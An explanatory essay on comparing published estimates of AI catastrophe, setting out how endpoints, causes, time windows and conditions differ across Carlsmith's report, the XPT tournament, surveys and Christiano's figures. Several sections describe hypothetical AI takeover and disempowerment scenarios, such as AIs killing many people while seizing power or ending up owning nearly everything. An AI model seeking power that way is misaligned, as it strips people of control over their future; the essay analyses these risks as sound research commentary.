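# Comparing published estimates of AI catastrophe: endpoints, causes and time windows

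## What an estimate of AI catastrophe has to specify

Researchers, forecasters and company executives have published dozens of estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The catastrophes they consider include the death of everyone, the death of a large share of people, and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control. Some of the estimates come from long reports, others from surveys and forecasting tournaments, and quite a few from a single remark in an interview. They range from below 0.01% to above 99.9%. The people giving them were mostly answering different questions, but news stories and campaign sites tend to list the numbers together as if everyone had answered the same one.

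Three of the better documented estimates of AI catastrophe range from 3% to 25%. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith put the chance at about 5% by 2070. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave 3% by 2100, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median of 25% before 2100. On a single scale, the safety leaders look five to eight times as worried as Carlsmith and the XPT's AI experts.

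One person could consistently give all three answers, because they cover different events. Carlsmith counted only catastrophes in which AI systems seize power that nobody meant them to have. The XPT experts estimated the chance that AI kills nearly everyone, so an AI takeover that left most people alive would not count. The survey question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment without specifying a cause. A nuclear war that wiped out humanity and did not involve AI would therefore count toward the survey's 25%, but not toward the other two estimates.

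### The four parts

A complete estimate fills in four blanks:

P(endpoint, from these causes, by date T, given B)

The endpoint is the outcome whose probability is being estimated. Carlsmith uses existential catastrophe, roughly meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. The XPT question uses human extinction or a world population under 5,000.

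The cause scope is the set of causes that count. Carlsmith's is narrow and would exclude a dictator using obedient AI to exterminate his enemies. A broader scope can include anything AI contributed to, but then it becomes less clear which catastrophes count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters in which some respondents thought AI was so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others saw the main non-AI routes as large risks in their own right.

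The time window is the period in which the catastrophe has to happen. It may end on a calendar date or start when somebody builds a given kind of AI ("within 10 years of powerful AI"). A calendar window normally starts on the day of the forecast, so "by 2100" covers four more years in a 2022 estimate than in a 2026 one.

The condition, B, is whatever the forecaster assumes. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of individual researchers' figures, includes three estimates that safety researcher Adam Gleave gave in one conversation in 2019, which differ only in B. He put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without any safety efforts, 30–40% with middling efforts and 10–20% with the best efforts he could picture. If an estimate has no condition, the forecaster has averaged over all such possibilities, including how hard people will try to prevent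 the harm.

Readers can easily mistake the probability of catastrophe given AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most work people do) for the probability that AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Her first probability is 10% and her second is 5%. Quoted without the condition, the two figures sound like different levels of worry.

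With the blanks filled in, the three opening figures look like this:

| Estimate | Endpoint | Causes | Window | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe through the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | AI that seeks power in unintended ways | 2021 to 2070 | None | About 5%; above 10% from May 2022 |
| XPT experts | Extinction, or under 5,000 people left | AI | 2022 to 2100 | None | 3% (median) |
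| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any, AI or not | 2026 to 2100 | None | 25% (median) |

### What "p(doom)" leaves open

The usual shorthand for all these numbers is "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Its earliest known use is a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Tyler was asking why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, referring to apocalyptic predictions in general. His examples in that exchange included the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written of a probability of 0.5, but not AI. The phrase became widely known only in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

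Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, did not coin the term "p(doom)" and dislikes it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compared trading p(doom) figures to the party game of trading guesses about when AGI will arrive, which he had spent two decades trying to stop. He would rather people told each other the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

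The label "p(doom)" doesn't specify any of the four parts of an estimate. On the endpoint, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *Taboo P(doom)* objects to combining these outcomes because preventing extinction and preventing disempowerment may well require different measures. On causes, the term now customarily refers only to AI, but a speaker's number may include one or both of the broad paths that Axios described, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* shows that the time window and conditions also vary. The meanings it lists include death from AI within 5–10 years, death from AI within 80–200 years, and death shortly after the arrival of AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability),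 assuming that it arrives.

The word "doom" also misleads some readers. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that the number is meant as the chance that a catastrophe happens, not the chance that it is already inevitable. Someone can think catastrophe is likely and also think that a decent policy would stop it.

### What kind of number it is

All of these estimates are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something. They can't be calculated from past frequencies, because we have no record of species that have built AGI. A forecaster who says 20% finds the outcome about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls in 100.

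People can be quite unsure of their own estimates. Carlsmith called his highly unstable and did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market. He gave numbers anyway, because readers would have learned less about what he believed from a phrase like "significant risk" and found it harder to disagree with him productively. AI Impacts notes that many of the people in its table describe their figures as quick, provisional or liable to change from day to day. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, offers 10–20% but, as Axios reports, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". So the difference between one person's 10% and another's 15% may not mean much, but a difference between 0.1% and 20% is hard to explain by day-to-day changes of mind.

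Many group estimates come from superforecasters, generalists whom the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes as having a record of accuracy over short time horizons. It is not known whether that skill extends to forecasts for 2100. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

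A group's estimate also depends on whether it is reported as a mean or a median. A few very high answers raise the mean, or average, but not the median, which is the middle answer. Among the 59 safety leaders, nine gave 70% or more, and the mean was 34% compared with a median of 25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, nearly three times the median of 5%. When one group's mean is compared with another group's median, part of the difference therefore comes from the choice of statistic. The campaign group PauseAI's list of p(doom) values includes the researchers' mean (labelled as such) alongside the XPT superforecasters' median.

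Medians also don't generally add up across outcomes. Suppose three forecasters put extinction at 1%, 5% and 30%, and disempowerment without extinction at 20%, 2% and 3%, respectively. Their totals for either outcome are 21%, 7% and 33%, so the median total is 21%. But the medians for the separate outcomes are 5% and 3%, which sum to only 8%. The means do add up (12% and 8.3% make 20.3%). Subtracting one published median from another is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the remaining risk, even when the same people answered both questions.

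### The inclusion rule

One relation between estimates holds whatever anyone believes about AI. Let N be a narrow outcome and W a wide one, such that every case of N is also a case of W. Then W consists of N plus whatever is in W but not in N, and these two pieces cannot both happen, so

P(W) = P(N) + P(W without N) ≥ P(N),

because no probability is below zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives 3% to extinction from AI by 2100 and 9% to a permanent loss of control to AI that people survive. Her answer for "either one" has to be 12%. If she says 2%, she has made a mistake, and one can put a price on it. At her own odds she would pay $3 for a ticket worth $100 if humanity goes extinct, and she would sell for $2 a ticket worth $100 if either outcome happens. Whoever takes the other side of both trades is $1 ahead at once and can never lose it, since her ticket pays only in cases where his does too.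 (Collecting after an extinction would be difficult, but the prices are still wrong.)

A broader event is at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. This rule applies to endpoints, causes and calendar windows, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, catastrophes from misaligned AI are some of the catastrophes from AI, and anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100. The rule doesn't apply to conditions. Assuming that AGI arrives will probably raise an estimate, and assuming excellent safety work will probably lower it, but those changes follow from beliefs about AGI and safety work rather than from logic.

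More importantly, the rule that a narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a wider one containing it applies to one consistent forecaster at a time. Estimates from two people can break it without either person making an error, and so can the medians of two groups. In the XPT, the experts' median was 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while the superforecasters' median was only 2.13% for AI killing more than 10% of humans within a five-year period by then. Extinction is, for practical purposes, the narrower outcome, because the population could not fall from 8 billion to under 5,000 by 2100 without more than halving within some five-year period. Each group's own medians are in the right order, with the experts giving 12% to the wider outcome and the superforecasters giving 0.38% to extinction. This is expected, because if every member of a group answers both questions consistently, the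 group's medians fall in the same order.

If one group's estimate for extinction is higher than another group's estimate for a wider outcome that includes it, the groups disagree about extinction. The superforecasters' median for the wider outcome is 2.13%, so their median for extinction cannot consistently be higher than that, while the experts' is 3%. The groups therefore differ on extinction by at least 0.87 percentage points, and no difference in definitions can explain the gap. This inference does not require the superforecasters' own extinction figure.

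### Four grades of comparability

Estimates are easiest to compare when all four parts match. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI estimated the probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group said 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. If both groups understood "existential catastrophe" in the same way, this difference of more than 160 times is entirely due to disagreement about the risk.

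When the parts differ but one outcome contains the other, the inclusion rule shows which probability must be at least as high, but not how large the difference is. The outcome the safety leaders estimated includes all of Carlsmith's, because his has an earlier deadline and a narrower cause, and permanent disempowerment counts in both. Anyone who accepts his 5% must therefore give the leaders' outcome a probability of at least 5%, or at least 10% if they accept his 2022 update.

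Carlsmith's 5% and the XPT experts' 3% can't be ranked because they count different events. An AI takeover in 2060 that leaves most people alive counts only toward Carlsmith's figure, while a plague that terrorists design with AI and that kills everyone in 2085 counts only toward the XPT's. Converting one figure into the other requires assumptions about how many takeovers end in near-total death, how the risk is spread over the decades, and how much extinction risk comes from AI that isn't seeking power. People can state and debate these assumptions, but the converted figure is only as good as they are. For example, Hadshar's table of XPT results sets forecasts for the death of 10% of humanity beside a figure of about 14% from Carlsmith's report, which a footnote says is for misaligned AI doing more than $1 trillion of damage. Treating these as the same question requires assuming that nearly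 every trillion-dollar disaster kills a tenth of the world, which is a poor assumption because Covid-19 did far more than $1 trillion of damage and killed well under 1%.

Some pairs of estimates have no agreed conversion, because converting between them depends on a value judgement. AI Impacts lists a 2019 estimate by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation. A 10% chance of losing all of the future's value would give that figure, and so would a certainty of losing a tenth of it. Converting the figure into a probability of takeover or extinction requires deciding how much of that value each would destroy, and two people with identical forecasts can disagree about that.

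## What counts as the catastrophe

Some endpoints set a threshold for the number of deaths and can be ranked from least to most demanding. Others concern who controls the future and could occur without anyone dying.

### Counting deaths

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risk experts, sets a low threshold for "catastrophic" harm of at least 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy also qualifies. The XPT used two much higher thresholds, the death of a tenth of humanity and near-total extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "extinction" only in the strict biological sense, in which no humans are left.

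| Endpoint | Condition | Deaths it takes today |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | 1 million, or none |
| A tenth of humanity dead | More than 10% of humans die within five years | About 800 million |
| Most of humanity dead | More than 60% of humans die within five years | About 5 billion |
| Near-extinction | Humanity is extinct or numbers fewer than 5,000 | All but 5,000 |
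| Literal extinction | No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains | Everyone |

For practical purposes, the outcomes in each row include those in the row below, so by the inclusion rule a consistent forecaster's probabilities cannot rise as you move down the table.

The five-year limits exclude slow declines, so a population that shrank by a tenth over forty years because people had fewer children would not meet the 10% condition. The cut-off at 5,000 counts a small surviving population as extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki would keep the two separate, because getting from a population that can no longer sustain itself to one that has died out takes further assumptions about biology and technology. Hadshar notes that the XPT's organisers used different wording in a follow-up survey, which asked only about "human extinction" and gave no population figure.

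### The Delphi study's low bar

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discriminatory outputs to misaligned AI, but experts rated only the kinds they knew about, so each kind had between 34 and 163 raters. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

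Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. The practical efforts lowered every mean, but none fell below 5% and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks were each at 12%, and the centralisation of power and inequality and unemployment were each at 11%. The mean for misaligned AI fell by 8 percentage points to 9%.

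These estimates are high for a five-year window. The XPT's AI experts put the probability of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.35%, about a sixtieth of the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues point out that their definition requires only 1 million deaths, while the XPT's required about 800 million. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

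The threshold was lower than even "1 million deaths" suggests. The experts worked from a table with ten columns for different types of harm, only one of which covered injury and death. In the infrastructure column, the example of a catastrophic outcome was several countries without power. Read literally, that is close to the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025. In the privacy column, a total surveillance state was enough to count as catastrophic.

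Saeri and colleagues warn that these anchors may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also think some experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture or quantify. The financial threshold started at $10 billion, but the team raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. As a result, a $50 billion loss falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". Equating $100 billion with 1 million deaths also implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas US regulators commonly value preventing one at over $10 million.

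So although the experts gave both environmental harm and weapons 12%, they may have been picturing large financial losses in one case and many deaths in the other. The figures also can't be combined into an overall risk. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated, which would normally make it lower.

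### Takeover, disempowerment and lost potential

An AI takeover happens when AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power. Forecasters need a more concrete definition, which the Forecasting Research Institute had trouble supplying. Its 2023 project asked when AI would have displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. A world in which people happily defer to wise AI advisers might meet that definition. The project's report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, says the definition may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. A critic of the project proposed asking instead whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He also required that either nobody had meant these AIs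 to take over from humanity, or somebody had and the AIs turned out to be badly misaligned.

Permanent disempowerment is a related idea, but it doesn't require AIs to seize anything. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way of getting it back. People might hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until the institutions needed to reverse those choices had become too weak. People could remain numerous and rich throughout. Neither ordinary delegation nor a temporary loss of control counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly separates permanent losses of control, such as extinction, from reversible ones.

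Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the three ideas. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research on extinction, gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential risk as one that could bring about the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life, or drastically and permanently reduce its potential to develop in desirable ways. Toby Ord, another philosopher, has a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Carlsmith quotes a passage in which Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure potential. One simple option Ord mentions is to call it a catastrophe when the best future still open to us is worth only a small fraction of the best one we could have reached before.

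In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves first considers defining existential catastrophe as human extinction. She rejects that definition, partly because humanity is bound to go extinct eventually. Bostrom's word "premature" deals with that problem but requires a judgement about what counts as too early. Defining the catastrophe as extinction also leaves out every future in which people survive but lose nearly all their prospects.

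None of these three endpoints corresponds to a fixed number of deaths. A population of 10 billion healthy people could be permanently disempowered, while a war that killed 5 billion might leave survivors who rebuild everything within a few centuries. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore describe the state of the world with three separate quantities, for biological survival, the capacities of civilisation and human agency, and don't add them up. The probability of existential catastrophe could even be higher than the probability that a tenth of humanity dies, because a bloodless takeover would count towards the first but not the second. One reader of the XPT results guessed that forecasts of existential catastrophe would fall between those for a tenth of humanity dying and those for extinction, which would be true if all existential catastrophes were very deadly.

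Sources also use the term "existential catastrophe" differently. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the people behind the XPT, describes the death of 10% of humanity as a type of existential catastrophe. Ord's definition excludes any disaster from which humanity fully recovers.

Sienicki and Sienicki count an existential catastrophe when at least one of three things happens: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment. These can overlap. If somebody gives them 3%, 2% and 8%, all that follows about the combined probability is

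8% ≤ P(at least one) ≤ 13%.

The chance of at least one of the three outcomes is 8% if the two rarer ones occur only together with disempowerment, and 13% if no two of the three coincide. It is 12.5% if the three are independent, but there is no general reason to think they are.

### Three hard cases

Leaving deadlines aside, three cases separate the definitions:

| Case | 10% dead in five years | Under 5,000 left | Literal extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe (Ord) |
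|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People live well on Earth while AIs take the rest of the reachable universe | No | No | No | Yes | Depends on what the AIs do with it |
| People hand over to successors they chose, then dwindle away over centuries | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No, if the successors flourish |
| AI kills all but 4,000 people, whose descendants recover fully | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

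In the first case nobody has died or suffered, but humanity no longer has any say over nearly all the matter and energy it might have used. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what the AIs do with those resources. Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which would presumably include AIs that people built, so little potential has been lost if they fill the galaxies with worthwhile lives. If they fill them with something worthless, almost all of it has been lost, even if life on Earth remains pleasant.

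The second case reverses this pattern. It is a complete biological extinction, but Ord says that "humanity" in his definition should include new kinds of moral agents if we give rise to them. Carlsmith would not count the handover as a catastrophe either, because his definition requires the catastrophe to be unintentional. Sienicki and Sienicki do classify extinction as existential, because they assume it ends humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could continue those prospects would have to specify what continuity requires and revise the classification.

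The case with 4,000 survivors counts as extinction in the XPT, and the only other endpoint in the table that it meets is the 10% threshold. This is a small exception to Hadshar's claim that Ord's definition is strictly broader than the XPT's. Ord's is broader in nearly every realistic case, but the XPT also counts near-extinctions followed by recovery, and chosen handovers if AI counts as their cause. Ord's definition excludes both, so someone who thought such outcomes likely could consistently give XPT extinction the higher probability. The inclusion rule holds between these two endpoints only if a population that falls below 5,000 never recovers and leaves no worthy successors.

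### One question, several readings

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders illustrates these ambiguities. The organisers of a meeting on existential security asked people due to attend, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

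The question doesn't specify a cause, and at least one respondent interpreted it broadly. They assigned most of their probability to knock-on effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. They thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause.

The comments differ most over "disempowerment". One respondent would not count a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. Another applied the word only to futures where humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many of those values. A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. One person wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

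Two people who agree on the probability of every outcome can still give very different answers if they define disempowerment differently. Suppose both expect extinction with probability 8%, a loss of control to AIs that discard human values with probability 5%, and a loss of control to AIs that preserve them with probability 20%. If one counts only the loss of values as disempowerment and the other counts any loss of control, the first will answer 13% and the second 33%. That gap is more than half the survey's interquartile range. Nobody asked the respondents for such a breakdown, so we can't tell how much of the real spread comes from definitions.

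The organisers warn that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve special attention. One critic thought that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field, and that memos circulated before the meeting had influenced their priorities. An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested.

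### A collapse lasting a million years

The Forecasting Research Institute took a different approach in its 2023 project with concerned and sceptical forecasters, and replaced "long-term potential" with things one could in principle measure. Its "existential catastrophe" is either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which has to begin before 2100 and can take two forms:

- world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break;
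- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break.

World GDP was about $100 trillion in 2022, so the first condition means losing roughly 99% of the economy. The million-year requirement represents permanence. No one could verify in 2100 that a collapse would last that long, but the forecasters knew what they were estimating.

The researchers first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. They gave up on it after interviews with experts, because they found no satisfactory way to decide whether a dystopia was unrecoverable or whether humanity's potential had been destroyed. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

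The critic who proposed the torture test disagreed, estimating that the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. In a typical takeover, he thought, the economy would grow enormously and whoever was in power would keep some humans alive, so neither threshold would be met. In one of his scenarios, AIs kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people while taking power, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of all resources, which is still enough to support a vast population. In another, AIs obtain legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property and end up owning nearly everything. In a third, AIs kill almost everyone but freeze some of the population and later revive humanity on a modest scale. He granted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful scenario would be.

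Before he gave that estimate, the researchers had told him about a check on their findings, in which they also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, compared with 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe. Using an endpoint that is easier to meet raised the sceptics' median about eightfold and the concerned group's by about 60%, but a very large gap remained between the groups.

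This is decent evidence that the two groups weren't divided only by an overly strict definition of collapse, but it doesn't settle the critic's objection. A takeover in which few people die counts towards neither figure, so lowering the threshold from near-total to 60% mortality can't show how many such takeovers the forecasters expected. The critic acknowledged that the concerned group seemed to disagree with him about how deadly takeovers would be. That seems right, because if extinction and collapse made up only a quarter of the takeover catastrophes they expected, their 20% would imply a total of about 80%, much higher than most people in the field would estimate.

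The researchers agreed that they needed to define control of resources and power precisely, and said they would use his scenarios when writing future questions about takeover.

### A 20% chance of doom and a 90% chance of existential catastrophe

One writer on LessWrong has taken the point about survivable takeovers much further. People who discuss p(doom) often have only the most extreme outcomes in mind. A future in which humanity keeps the Solar System, while AIs take the other 4 billion or so galaxies within reach, might not strike them as doom at all. The writer classes it as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because almost everything humanity could have become is permanently out of reach. On that reading someone could say "20%" and still believe this:

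P(existential catastrophe) = P(doom) + P(existential catastrophe without doom) = 20% + 70 to 78% = 90 to 98%.

The probabilities are consistent because doom is the narrower event. The writer complains that a speaker can defend a low probability of doom and still leave listeners thinking that humanity will probably keep its future.

The large middle term rests on the claim that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humanity but a great deal by giving it a large share of the universe. If that is right, AIs that had picked up some human sensibilities in training might well spare humanity, and survival with hardly any resources is a fairly likely result.

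Some readers doubted that this middle ground is as likely as the argument requires. One thought it very unlikely that an AI would take over most of the universe and yet respect humanity's boundaries. This reader argued that history suggests a faction with such an advantage would wipe us out. In that case, extinction and existential catastrophe would have similar probabilities, and the wording would hardly matter. The writer replied that this is a disagreement about the forecast, and that people who expect different futures still need to use words in the same way to find out where they disagree.

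Another objection is that this scenario, even if it happened, wouldn't have to be a catastrophe. AIs that leave the Solar System to humans have decided that this is a good use of it, which suggests that their values aren't wholly alien. They would then probably do broadly good things elsewhere too, and Bostrom's definition counts them as Earth-originating intelligent life. I think this is the strongest reply. It doesn't refute the arithmetic, but it shows that the 70–78% depends on the extra assumption that the AIs' use of the universe would be worth little.

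Other readers objected to the vocabulary. They thought it absurd to put the loss of galaxies that nobody owns in the same category as everyone's violent death, since most people judge a future against what they have now. In ordinary English, an "existential" threat to a country is one that could destroy it, not one that could limit its growth. One reader added that it would be odd to call a civilisation doomed if it flourished at home after deciding that settling other galaxies was too expensive. The writer replied that "extinction" already covers the case where everyone dies, and that decisions people make soon about advanced AI could permanently forfeit the larger future. Readers also disagreed about how much potential must be lost before the loss is "drastic", and some would not call it that if the future achieved even 1% of what was possible.

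The writer advises dropping the word "doom" and giving a separate probability for permanent disempowerment. A very high estimate for extinction, or a very low one for existential catastrophe, is clear without the separate figure, because either one leaves little probability for futures in which people survive but have lost control.

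## How much one forecaster's number changes with the endpoint

Two published estimates can differ because the forecasters chose different endpoints or because they expect different futures. Comparing two answers from the same person mostly rules out the second explanation. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 and the chance that it causes extinction by 2100. She bases both estimates on the same beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how governments will react, so the gap between the two estimates comes from the endpoint.

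When the inclusion rule applies to a narrow outcome N and a wider outcome W, the ratio of her two answers has an exact meaning:

P(N) / P(W) = P(N given W)

Dividing a forecaster's probability for a narrower endpoint by her probability for a wider one that includes it gives the chance she assigns to the narrower outcome if the wider one happens. For example, someone who gives 12% to the death of at least a tenth of humanity and 3% to extinction thinks that one in four such disasters would end in extinction. That is still her opinion, and other people may disagree.

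The ratio also helps when two people have answered different questions. If Ann has estimated N and Ben has estimated W, then

Ann's P(N) / Ben's P(W) = [Ann's P(W) / Ben's P(W)] × Ann's P(N given W).

The part in square brackets measures their disagreement about a single event, and the last term is the effect of the endpoint. Suppose Ann puts the chance of extinction at 5%, and Ben puts the chance that a tenth of humanity dies at 10%. If Ann thinks a quarter of such disasters end in extinction, she would put the chance of Ben's outcome at 20%, twice his estimate, even though her published number is lower.

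Comparing a forecaster's estimates isolates the effect of the endpoint only if they cover the same period. In its 2023 project with concerned and sceptical forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, a halving of the population through misaligned AI, and average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40%, twice its 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median was 30%, which is 250 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100. Because the endpoint and the deadline both changed, these figures don't show how much of the 250-fold increase is due to each.

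### Christiano's list

In 2023 Paul Christiano published his answers to several versions of the question after people misread some figures he had given on a podcast. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
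| Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The takeover row has no deadline, but Christiano said that almost all of its probability falls within the same ten years. The three rows therefore cover roughly the same period.

The 46% includes every case in which most people die, so mass death accounts for 20/46, or about 43%, of the probability he gives to irreversible failure. Changing the endpoint from mass death to any irreversible failure multiplies his estimate by 2.3. The difference is larger if the causes are also restricted. He gives 11% to mass death caused by a takeover, so two people could quote estimates from him that differ by more than a factor of four, depending on which outcomes and causes they count.

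Christiano gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most people die. Although the two figures are close, the outcomes overlap in only 11 percentage points, so he thinks most people would die in half of all takeovers (11/22). The other 9 points of the 20% are cases where most people die without a takeover, so the chance of at least one of the two outcomes is 22 + 9 = 31%.

One reader, who put the chance of irreversible damage at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure for it was closer to 20% than to 50%. That would have put their estimates about a factor of four apart, but when compared on the same endpoint, they differed by less than a factor of two.

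The list doesn't give a separate figure for extinction. Christiano used "most" to mean more than half, and he said his 20% was also fairly close to the average share of humanity he expected to die. He admitted that he had been imprecise in treating mass death without a takeover as about as likely as extinction.

He also told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. Those swings roughly halve or double the odds. The same swings in his other figures would put the 46% anywhere from about 30% to 63%, and the 20% from about 11% to 33%. If both move together, as they probably would if his mood changed, the ratio of the first to the second stays between 1.9 and 2.7. If they move in opposite directions, it could reach 5.7 or fall below 1, which would violate the inclusion rule. So his ratios are probably steadier than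 his probabilities, but still too uncertain to report to a decimal place.

Another researcher replied with rough estimates of 24% for takeover, 31% for doom including misuse, and 33% for futures that fit none of the categories. In about half of the takeovers this researcher imagined, many people go on to live reasonable lives, so the estimate for everyone dying was lower, at 15–20%. The researcher noticed that these numbers were similar to Christiano's, and guessed that the similarity mostly showed how little information such numbers contain.

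### Extinction and catastrophe in the XPT

The XPT offers the same kind of comparison for whole groups, at three dates. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Karger told 80,000 Hours that they first forecast alone, then revised their numbers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams, and in the last stage each team saw the others' forecasts. Participants had to explain their numbers throughout and wrote more than 5 million words.

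Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward forecasters for accuracy. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, in which forecasters also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more the closer they get. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends such methods for questions whose outcomes will be known too late to score. These methods reward forecasters for predicting their peers' answers, and people who do that well may or may not be good at predicting the future.

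The AI medians Hadshar reports come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. In the tournament, "catastrophe" means the death of 10% of humanity, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| *Extinction as a share of catastrophe* | *1%* | *4%* | *18%* |
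| Experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| *Extinction as a share of catastrophe* | *6%* | *22%* | *25%* |

The share rises with time in both groups. A plausible reason is that an AI of the near future might help start a war or a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, but killing nearly everyone would take far more capable systems, which forecasters expected to come later if at all. A conversion factor taken from the 2100 column would therefore be wrong for 2030, by a factor of about 18 among superforecasters.

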